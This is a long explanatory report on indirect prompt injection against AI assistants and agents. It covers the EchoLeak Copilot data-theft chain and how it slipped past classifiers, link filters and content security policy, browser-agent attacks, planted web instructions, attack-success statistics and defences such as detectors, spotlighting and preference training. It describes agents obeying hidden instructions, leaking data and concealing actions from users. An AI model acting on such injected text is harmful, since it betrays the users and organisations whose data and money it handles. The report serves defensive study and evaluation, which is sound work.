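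Copilot first had to retrieve the email. The researchers did not know how its search worked, but they assumed that it split long texts into pieces and compared each piece with the question. So they wrote one long email that covered many things employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the attack instructions under each. Copilot then retrieved the email for a range of questions. The email met the same retrieval condition that Zou and colleagues described, but it did so by covering many likely questions instead of copying one.

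When an employee's question led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question in the course of normal work.

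Microsoft had protections against much of this, and the researchers bypassed four of them. Classifiers were supposed to stop injected text before it reached the model, but the email passed because it read like a request to its recipient and never mentioned an AI. This is hard to fix by training a better classifier, because business email is full of requests, and this one became an attack only when a model carried it out.

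A second protection removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual link syntax but not an alternative that the chat window also accepted, and the same gap applied to images. Microsoft's content security policy was then supposed to block the image by letting the page load images only from approved domains. But one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the data went out through Microsoft's own server. Finally, Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email told its supposed reader not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

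The classifiers' failure to catch the email and Copilot's omission of the citation are specific to language models. The gap in the link filter and the approved service that fetched outside addresses are familiar web security mistakes. These mistakes mattered less when outsiders could not write content into that page, but an attacker who could make the model write it could use them to complete the attack.

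Ravia argues that the best warning sign was that text from outside the organisation, in the email, directed the model to use information from inside it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". A check for such violations would not need to judge whether a sentence sounds like an attack, but it would have to track where each piece of text came from after the model has mixed them together, which is hard.

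Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, after some earlier partial work, and customers had nothing to install. The details became public on June 11. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes changes that strip the alternative link form and embedded images from incoming outside content. It also mentions reports of new options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. These measures reduce two of the three conditions, the outward channel and the untrusted text, but they don't make the model better at recognising an instruction it should ignore.

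Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected, and Aim Labs knew of none. Outsiders have to rely largely on Microsoft for this information, because a victim would have noticed little beyond an image that failed to load.

EchoLeak was less new than some accounts suggest. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, although the only thefts were the researchers' own tests. Willison had already seen the basic method, writing private data into a link, in a dozen products, including Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found by a researcher in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link. Unlike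 EchoLeak, that attack required the user to click the link.

In June 2026, Microsoft published an advisory on CVE-2026-42824, another flaw that could let an outsider obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft classified this one as command injection and had fully mitigated it by the time the advisory came out.

### The browser agents of 2026

Attackers could make Copilot leak data, but they could not make it do much else. Newer agents work inside a browser where the user is already logged in to email, documents and business accounts. In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, treats the attacks as four cases of one flaw. According to Adversa AI's summary, they included attacks on ChatGPT's connections to other services and on agents' stored memory.

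The best-documented public case is Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. It has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click came from the user or from another program. Manifold Security found that any other extension with access to the claude.ai page could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had turned on the "Act without asking" mode. In the default mode, Claude still asks for approval before it acts.

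Manifold reported its findings on May 21. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports as resolved. OffSeq, a service that tracks vulnerabilities, says Anthropic was handling the matter as part of a broader issue. Manifold disagreed that the matter was resolved. Eight releases later, it found the same code in version 1.0.80, and The Hacker News (2026) examined that version and confirmed the finding. There was no patch as of July 14.

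This was not prompt injection in the strict sense, because the malicious extension could start only the nine set tasks and could not give Claude its own instructions. An earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, had let outside programs submit any prompt, and Anthropic had responded in May by restricting them to those nine tasks. Manifold objected that the fix limited the available tasks without checking which program was requesting them.

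Constantin is right that these attacks have something in common, since in each one an outsider uses the user's access. But they need different fixes. Ordinary code can check whether a click is genuine, while no comparable check exists for a sentence in an email, so treating the July disclosures as a single flaw could mislead a developer about how easily each can be fixed.

A few weeks later, at the Black Hat security conference in August, researchers showed that injection through web content still worked against the same class of product. Their PleaseFix attacks targeted agents including OpenAI's Atlas browser and Claude in Chrome. Emails, social media posts, calendar invitations and web pages redirected the agents from the user's task, and the effects crossed from one logged-in tab to another. The demonstrations reached email, files and accounts, though the researchers did not confirm widespread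 use by criminals. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* also notes that approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack. Such a prompt helps only if it appears before the harmful step and lets the user see that something is wrong. In the WhatsApp case, the user would have seen a request to send a message with a tool they used every day, which might not have looked suspicious.

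## How often injection is attempted and how often it succeeds

EchoLeak and PleaseFix showed that injection could work against widely used products, but such demonstrations do not measure how often attackers try it or how often an attempt succeeds. The risk to a business depends on both. An attack that works one time in a hundred hardly matters to a shop that gets one hostile email a year, but it is costly for a shop that gets a thousand.

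### Planted instructions on the public web

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A machine-learning detector would have needed too much computing power for so many pages, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and then reviewed the 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about injection contain the same phrases. The team confirmed 12,075 matches as injections.

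Another 3,300 or so cases came from searching directly for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Because of how they were found, these cases help describe what injections look like but not how common they are.

The confirmed cases in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across only 285 hosts. The true number is higher because a phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login, and a site could show its planted text only to AI agents.

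The table gives the aims of all 15,387 confirmed instructions. Some had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim of the planted text | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
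| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators had planted 78% of these injections, and only about 1% came from visitors' contributions, such as forum comments. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Much of this seems to be website owners trying to frustrate the bots that copy their pages. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained planted text then.

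Google also searched Common Crawl, using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people checked them. It found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and a few attempts at theft or destruction, most of them crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not estimate how common they were, so the rise may have started from a very small number.

### Criminal interest

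These counts cover the public web, which is easy to search, but leave out email, the shop's main exposure. In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with prices starting at about $150 a month. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, one sample PDF produced no warnings on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners. A sample invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar even though the recipient had not accepted it, so an assistant summarising the day's meetings could read it.

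An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but it doesn't show that the tool works. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the hidden text in the PDF as the seller intended. It also suggested that criminals have been slow to take up injection because tricking people still works well. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, noted in November that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

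A few cases come from outside the forums. Proofpoint cites a scam page with text meant to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This is similar to the false refund because the attacker wants the agent to spend money.

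### What counts as a success

The usual measure of how well injection works is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The measured success rate can depend heavily on what researchers count as an attempt and what they count as a success. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when every run in which the agent used the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, and 1.2% when the call's arguments also had to match. At the shop, the looser method would count a legitimate refund for the broken lamp as a successful attack if the attacker had also wanted a refund. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses the stricter standard, which requires the agent to call the right function with the right arguments.

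Mistakes can also make a system look safer than it is. *Silent Failures* describes a test set-up that dropped 91% of the attacks before the agent saw them, yet counted each one as an attempt.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) studies how an attack's position in a chain of tool calls affects its success rate. The rate for each position is the share of 20 scenarios in which the attacker's target text appears in the arguments of an action the agent takes. With so few scenarios, a different outcome in one changes the rate by five percentage points, so small differences between rates mean little.

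An attack success rate on its own also rewards a useless agent. If the shop's assistant ignored every email, no injection would ever succeed. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, deals with this by measuring usefulness and security in the same runs. It gives an agent simulated accounts and tools, then pairs a user task with an injection task. In the shop's terms, the user task might be to tell a customer when the lamp will arrive, and the injection task to refund a stranger. After the run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see which of the two the agent has done. AgentDojo reports three scores:

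- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of task pairs in which the agent completes the user task without doing what the attacker wanted.
- The attack success rate is the share of task pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

An assistant that ignored every email would score 0% on all three. One that resisted the injection but abandoned the customer's question when it noticed something suspicious would have a low attack success rate, but its utility under attack would fall well below its benign utility. The shop would then know that anyone could stop the assistant from working by sending it suspicious text.

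According to *AutoPI* (2026), early versions of such benchmarks came with a small set of hand-written injections, and most published success rates still rely on a fixed set. A model can do well against those injections and remain vulnerable to new ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, likewise concluded from its own experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to adapt as systems become resistant to known attacks.

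### From text found online to paid attackers

The attacks already on the web are probably the weakest that anyone has tested. The people who wrote them did not know which model would read them. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of their confirmed injections, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed-source models and reached 8.0% for small open models reading plain text. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

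Some of the low rates are misleading. Models given the complete server response followed the injection only 0.2% of the time, but about a quarter of all runs in this setup ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

As a rough estimate from these results, an agent reading a million randomly chosen pages would meet about eight with planted instructions. If it followed 1.6% of them, it would follow about one for every eight million pages, and that instruction would probably be a nuisance rather than an attempt at theft. But real agents don't choose pages at random, and a thief who targets the shop will tailor the instructions to the shop's assistant.

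Targeted attacks succeed much more often. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, invited the public to try indirect injection on 13 models for a share of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The 464 participants wrote text to go into an email, web page, code file or similar source that an agent was reading for an ordinary task. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user.

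Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models. Differences between model families seemed to come more from training than from general ability, whose correlation with resistance was weak and not statistically significant.

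Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. Of these, 12.8% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues calculated the success rate from all attempts instead, and that total is closer to the number of emails an attacker would have to send.

Sustained attacks could succeed even when the success rate per attempt was low. At least one injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

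Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The shop's attacker would have to guess both. But the rates are averages across people of very different skill, a few of whom found the most widely useful attacks. An expert with the same information would probably do better.

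*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform. The contest included attacks through an agent's chat window and attempts to obtain violent or unlawful content, so its results mix prompt injection with jailbreaking.

Both contests used environments built for testing, which may be harder to attack than real products. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), from the German security research centre CISPA, covers 37 real applications, 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions. It used 143,745 queries, exactly enough to try every combination once. The real applications were more vulnerable than those used in research settings. A model's good score in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence about a product built on it, which has a different system prompt and different tools.

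In its evaluation, CISPA also found that simple attack instructions were more effective than complex ones. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, however, adding imitation reasoning made attacks far more successful. The two tests used different applications and attacks, so both results may be right for their own conditions. CISPA's result means that someone attacking the shop may not need much skill.

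### Why developers' figures cannot be ranked

Model developers also publish their own injection results. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for that model: 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect, or failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The indirect rate matters more for the shop's assistant, because the hostile text arrives in an email.

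*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses an automated attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan trained on a range of attack strategies, including techniques from its contests. The company collected 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents, replayed each one from the point where an outsider could have planted text, and let Shade write the injection. The technical report warns against simple comparisons between models because Shade was trained against Claude models and may be better at attacking them. A session recorded with one model can also lead to odd behavior when another model takes over partway through.

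PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newer models. If that is right, the scores of zero on other benchmarks reflected the limits of their attacks. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its point about weak tests agrees with *AutoPI*.

The table sets several of these rates side by side to show how little they have in common.

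| Model and test | Source of the attacks | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's figures | OpenAI's evaluation | The model fails to resist an indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public contest | People who knew the conversation and the goal | A harmful action, usually concealed from the user | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, contest attacks run again | Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | The same | 2.5% |
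| Closed-source models, web pages | Text found on public websites | The summary follows the planted instruction | 0.6% |

The attackers, tasks and definitions of success all differ between the first two rows, so the rows aren't evidence that an older Claude model resists injection better than GPT-6 Sol. The two Claude rows differ by a factor of five, even though the model and nearly all the scenarios are the same, because the second test left out every attack that had never worked on any model.

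The choice of attacks can also favor particular models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on a weak model would therefore make a strong model look almost perfectly secure.

Tests also differ in how many tries the attacker gets. Some allow one try at each task, while others allow many and count the task as lost if any of them works. Tests of the model alone also omit the filters and approval prompts that a finished product may add. A fair ranking would change one thing at a time, as Salbego (2026) did in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, which tested 14 models with adaptive attacks.

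### A hundred emails at 1%

Even a reliable success rate covers only one attempt, and sending another email costs almost nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so an attacker who sends the shop 100 emails will probably get at least one false refund. At the contest's 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the probability would be 39%, and at GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% it would be 95%.

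Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attacker sends the same email 100 times and the model always responds the same way, the 100 emails amount to one attempt, and the probability that any of them succeeds stays at 1%. Models' responses do vary somewhat from run to run, but the wording of the attack matters a great deal. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, whereas attempts in general had very low success rates. Resending an email that has already failed is likewise a poor choice.

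Differences between applications have a similar effect. If injections always work on one shop assistant in a hundred and never on the rest, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks a shop at random and sends it 100 emails still has only a 1% chance of success. Real applications lie between this extreme and the independent case. If the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts and the average rate is 1%, such differences can only reduce the 63% chance of success, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ rises more and more slowly as p increases.

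An attacker who sees the assistant's replies can use them to improve the next email and raise their chance of success above 63%. In the contest, successes against several models began to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an approach that had worked. The shop can also learn from the attempts. A staff member who notices ten strange emails about refunds can block the sender before the other ninety arrive.

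Attack outcomes are also not independent across shops that use the same model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks in the contest worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an email that works against one assistant has a good chance of working against others. A payment service with a thousand such shops as customers might see no false refunds for months and then hundreds in one day.

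## Defences that mark, filter or train against injected text

A shop can try to stop an injection at several points before the model acts on it. Software can check each email for hostile text, or remove the parts the assistant doesn't need. The application can mark the email as untrusted when it builds the prompt. The model's developer can also train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. None of these measures changes the assistant's permissions, so an injection that gets past them can still make the assistant issue a refund.

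### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that scores each incoming text by how likely it is to contain an injection. The application blocks texts that score above a threshold, or holds them for a person to read. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless texts.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector, AEGIS, with ten existing ones, using eight kinds of attack and the seven language tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows AEGIS and four of the others. A plain injection only adds an instruction to the data, while a combined one uses several known tricks to get the model to follow it.

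| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Plain injections missed | Combined injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 92.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 38.6% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 2.4% | 77.5% | 0.9% |
| DeBERTa detector (Protect AI) | 0.6% | 99.5% | 75.0% |
| AEGIS | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Prompt Guard caught every injection, but only because it flagged almost all text, including harmless text. Protect AI's detector rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly every plain injection, probably because these injections look like ordinary requests.

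AEGIS detects injected instructions from the internal activity of the model it protects, where instructions and factual text form fairly distinct patterns. It combines evidence from several layers and adds about 120 milliseconds per text. The paper's prose gives a false-alarm rate of 0.29%, but its results table gives 2.9%, which fits the reported accuracy. A shop that uses a closed model through an API can't run AEGIS because it has no access to the model's internal activity. The messages in its inbox would also be harder to classify than a language benchmark, since honest customers write instructions too.

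Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 documents, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged documents, or about 9%, are hostile. In general, if h is the hostile share of all documents, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the hostile share of flagged documents is

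dh ÷ ( dh + a(1 − h) )

With AEGIS's rates from the table, about 3% of flagged documents would be hostile. For half of them to be hostile at 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. If an agent read random web pages, and eight per million contained planted instructions, as Khodayari and colleagues found, only about one flagged page in 1,300 would contain one.

In the first example, a shop that deleted every flagged email would lose 999 honest messages to stop 95 of the 100 hostile ones. Having staff read the flagged emails is more practical, since they are only about 1% of the total. But more than nine in ten would be harmless, and staff who keep approving harmless emails may stop reading closely.

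A detector can do much better when its developer knows which attack to look for. Rahman and Kim prompted GPT-4o-mini only to decide whether a web page contained a request to disclose, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 hostile pages and none of the clean ones. They treat this as an upper bound because their prompt described the attack and none of the pages were designed to evade the detector.

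### Cleaning tool results

An application can also pass on only the information it needs, without deciding whether the rest is hostile. To refund the lamp, the assistant needs the price from the order record but not the courier's notes beside it. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) apply this principle to tool results in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*. When the agent calls a tool, a model first specifies the expected data, its format and its limits. It then extracts only the data that fits from the result. For example, a date must be in a date format, and an age must fall between 0 and 120. A planted instruction would normally fail such tests.

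Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need the whole text. For these, Yu and colleagues added a trigger check, which gives the text to a model and tests whether the text prompts a tool call. If it does, the model removes the words responsible before the agent receives the rest.

They tested both steps together on AgentDojo, which measures usefulness and security in the same runs. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with attack success for the strongest of three fixed attacks.

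| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 26% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 70% | 23% |
| User's request repeated after the data | 69% | 15% |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 4% |
| Parsing, then the trigger check | 48% | 0.5% |
| The trigger check, then parsing | 44% | 0.3% |

Cleaning nearly eliminated these attacks, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. The drop was larger for Qwen3-32B, which completed 84% of these tasks without a defence and 45% or 37% with cleaning, depending on the order of the steps. Each extra model call can add a mistake, such as removing information the task required.

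The cleaner also misses attacks that change a value without adding a tool call. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, but the record the agent looks up contains the attacker's email address in place of the doctor's. The false address has the right format and the user asked for a payment, so the cleaner lets it through. A false refund amount in the shop's order record would pass for the same reason. This is the task tampering that Zhang and colleagues described, and detecting it requires checking who supplied the value.

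### Marking untrusted text

Once the application has decided which text to pass to the model, it can tell the model which parts to distrust. The easiest way is a warning in the system prompt, but its effect depends heavily on the wording. When Rahman and Kim changed GPT-4o's rule for protecting a secret to forbid passing it on "in any form", attack success fell from 31.9% to zero. Attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time when they removed that phrase and kept only a list of forbidden actions.

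Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, paired a warning with a change to the untrusted text itself. They tested three kinds of change:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** repeats a marker throughout the document, for example in place of every space.
- **Encoding** converts the document into another form, such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

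In each case, the system prompt explains the change and says not to follow instructions in that text. The Microsoft team wrote 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack as successful only if it completely displaced the task. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without spotlighting, 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded. A warning alone made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

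Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding badly reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance, though GPT-4 did well on most tests. The near-zero attack rates for encoding came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which may have failed to follow the planted instructions only because it couldn't decode them.

Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns the markers can put the closing one in the document and continue as if the untrusted part had ended. They recommend choosing a new random marker for each request. An attacker has one chance in Nᵏ of guessing a marker of k characters drawn from a set of N, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. Cryptographic tags in prompts are a more formal version of the same idea. Randomness makes the marker hard to forge, but the defence still depends on the model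 treating the marked text as untrusted.

They also tried a system prompt with worked examples of injected instructions being ignored, which reduced attack success to below 5%. They put little weight on this result because the examples and the test attacks drew on the same knowledge of how people attack models.

It is not clear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues suspected that it makes the boundary between texts more obvious. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found in experiments that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the injection. If so, its success depends partly on how an attack divides into tokens, and it would probably be weaker in some languages.

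### Training the model to rank its instructions

Spotlighting relies on a model that may not have been trained on the application's markers. A developer can instead train the model on the role labels it already receives, as Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did at OpenAI with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They gave system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, then the model's earlier outputs, then tool results.

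A model that ignored every instruction below the system message would be useless, so the training data included lower-level instructions it should follow. The team split requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into parts and placed these at different levels. They trained the model to give the same answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never received them, or to refuse if it could not otherwise continue. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. To produce realistic attacks, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when the first model followed them.

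The trained model resisted attacks better in every test. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. It also ignored or refused some harmless requests, but Wallace and colleagues expected more training data to solve this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

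This training makes it more important for the application to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to any text under a privileged label. If the shop's developer pastes a customer's email into the user message, the training works in the attacker's favour. Correct labels aren't a complete defence either, since Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can outweigh its label.

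### Separate channels and preference training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) aims to give language models something like the separate channel that telephone networks use for control signals. Early networks carried control tones on the same line as voices, and callers found that they could make free calls by imitating the tones. The lasting fix was to move the control signals to their own channel.

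StruQ combines a front end with a specially trained model. The front end takes the developer's prompt and the data separately, puts reserved tokens between them, and removes anything in the data that imitates those tokens. The model is trained on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, so that it learns to answer only the developer's prompt. It still receives the prompt and data as one sequence, so how well it separates them depends on its training.

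With StruQ, every hand-written attack tested succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks, which search for effective wording, succeeded more often. On a Llama model, StruQ cut the success rate of one such attack from 97% to 9%, but that of another, which uses the model's internals to guide its search, only from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to the training objective. StruQ minimises

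−log p( y⁺ | x )

where x is an input containing an injection, y⁺ is the response to the developer's instruction, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that response. This makes the right answer more likely but doesn't specify a wrong one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible responses of ten tokens, so raising the probability of one of them may hardly affect the response the attacker wants.

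SecAlign trains on both responses. Its objective is to minimise

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
- x and y⁺ are the input and the desired response, as before.
- y⁻ is the undesired response, which carries out the injected instruction.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to input x.
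- π₀(y | x) is the same probability for a fixed copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a positive constant, set to 0.1, that scales the effect of changes in these probabilities.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Training rewards the model for making the desired response more likely, and the undesired response less likely, than they were at the start. Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the desired response becomes twice as likely and the undesired one a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.38. The fixed copy keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior. Training on just the difference between the two log-probabilities tends to produce incoherent text.

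The training pairs need no human labelling. SecAlign took an ordinary training example, such as a request to summarise an article, and added an instruction from another randomly chosen example to its data. The dataset already contained the correct answers to both instructions, so the answer to the original instruction became y⁺ and the answer to the added one became y⁻. Training adjusted less than 0.5% of each model's weights and ran on four data-centre GPUs.

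The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack they tried on two models.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign did not reduce either model's general usefulness, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, while StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 points. The team also tried one hand-written attack on GPT-4o mini, which reportedly uses the instruction hierarchy, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. They could not run their strongest attacks on that model because they had only API access.

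In these tests, the injected instruction was only to print a fixed phrase, and no tools were involved. Rahman and Kim used a SecAlign model to run a tool-using agent that held a secret, and wrote pages that presented the secret as a routine field to fill in. The attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the undefended model with the page in a separate channel and 21.2% with no separation. They warn against ranking the three, because each rate came from a single run, and two runs of an identical GPT-4o set-up had differed by about 8 points. SecAlign was installed correctly, since it blocked all 20 attempts at a standard injection that worked every time on the undefended model. But it had not been trained for tool use, so the test shows that it failed to generalise to a new setting.

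*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking defences of this kind with attacks designed around the model's architecture. A company that uses a closed model through an API also can't apply StruQ or SecAlign itself, so it depends on whatever training the provider has done.

### Attackers who learn from failure

Many of the low success rates above come from tests using attacks that researchers fixed in advance. The October 2025 study *The Attacker Moves Second* broke 12 defences by adapting its attacks to them.

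In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how long defences last under such pressure. They put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them through the chat window. The attacker made ten attempts per round and used the responses to plan the next round. Both attacker and target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A defence counted as broken when a response scored at least 0.9 out of 1, the score for revealing all three secrets.

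| Defence | Rounds until it broke |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter plus a detector | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority labels in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Unbroken after 500 |
| All of the above | Unbroken after 500 |

The paper describes one long campaign for each defence that broke, so a second campaign could change the order of close results. The priority labels were only text in the prompt, without the training that Wallace and colleagues used. After 25 rounds, none of these defences had broken, though the five without an output filter had all leaked something. Their scores then stayed near zero for long periods before jumping to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a short test would have made the defences look much stronger.

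The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. It withstood three runs of 5,000 attacks each. That is partly because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches, so both would have missed a paraphrased or encoded secret. Deep and most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

The experiment used direct injection, and its results don't fully apply to the shop. An output filter works when a known string should never leave the system. The shop has no such string for refunds, because a false refund of $40 looks exactly like a genuine one.

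### Stacking defences

If each defence misses different attacks, a combination should miss fewer. Ahmed and colleagues combined three defences for chatbots that retrieve documents. Their system screens what users type, ranks text by its source when building the prompt, and checks the model's response. Across 5,080 samples and three models, it cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless cases and added a median delay of 61 milliseconds.

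Deep and colleagues also found some benefit from combining defences. When they used all their defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.10. When they used each of those defences alone, leaks eventually scored 0.9 or more.

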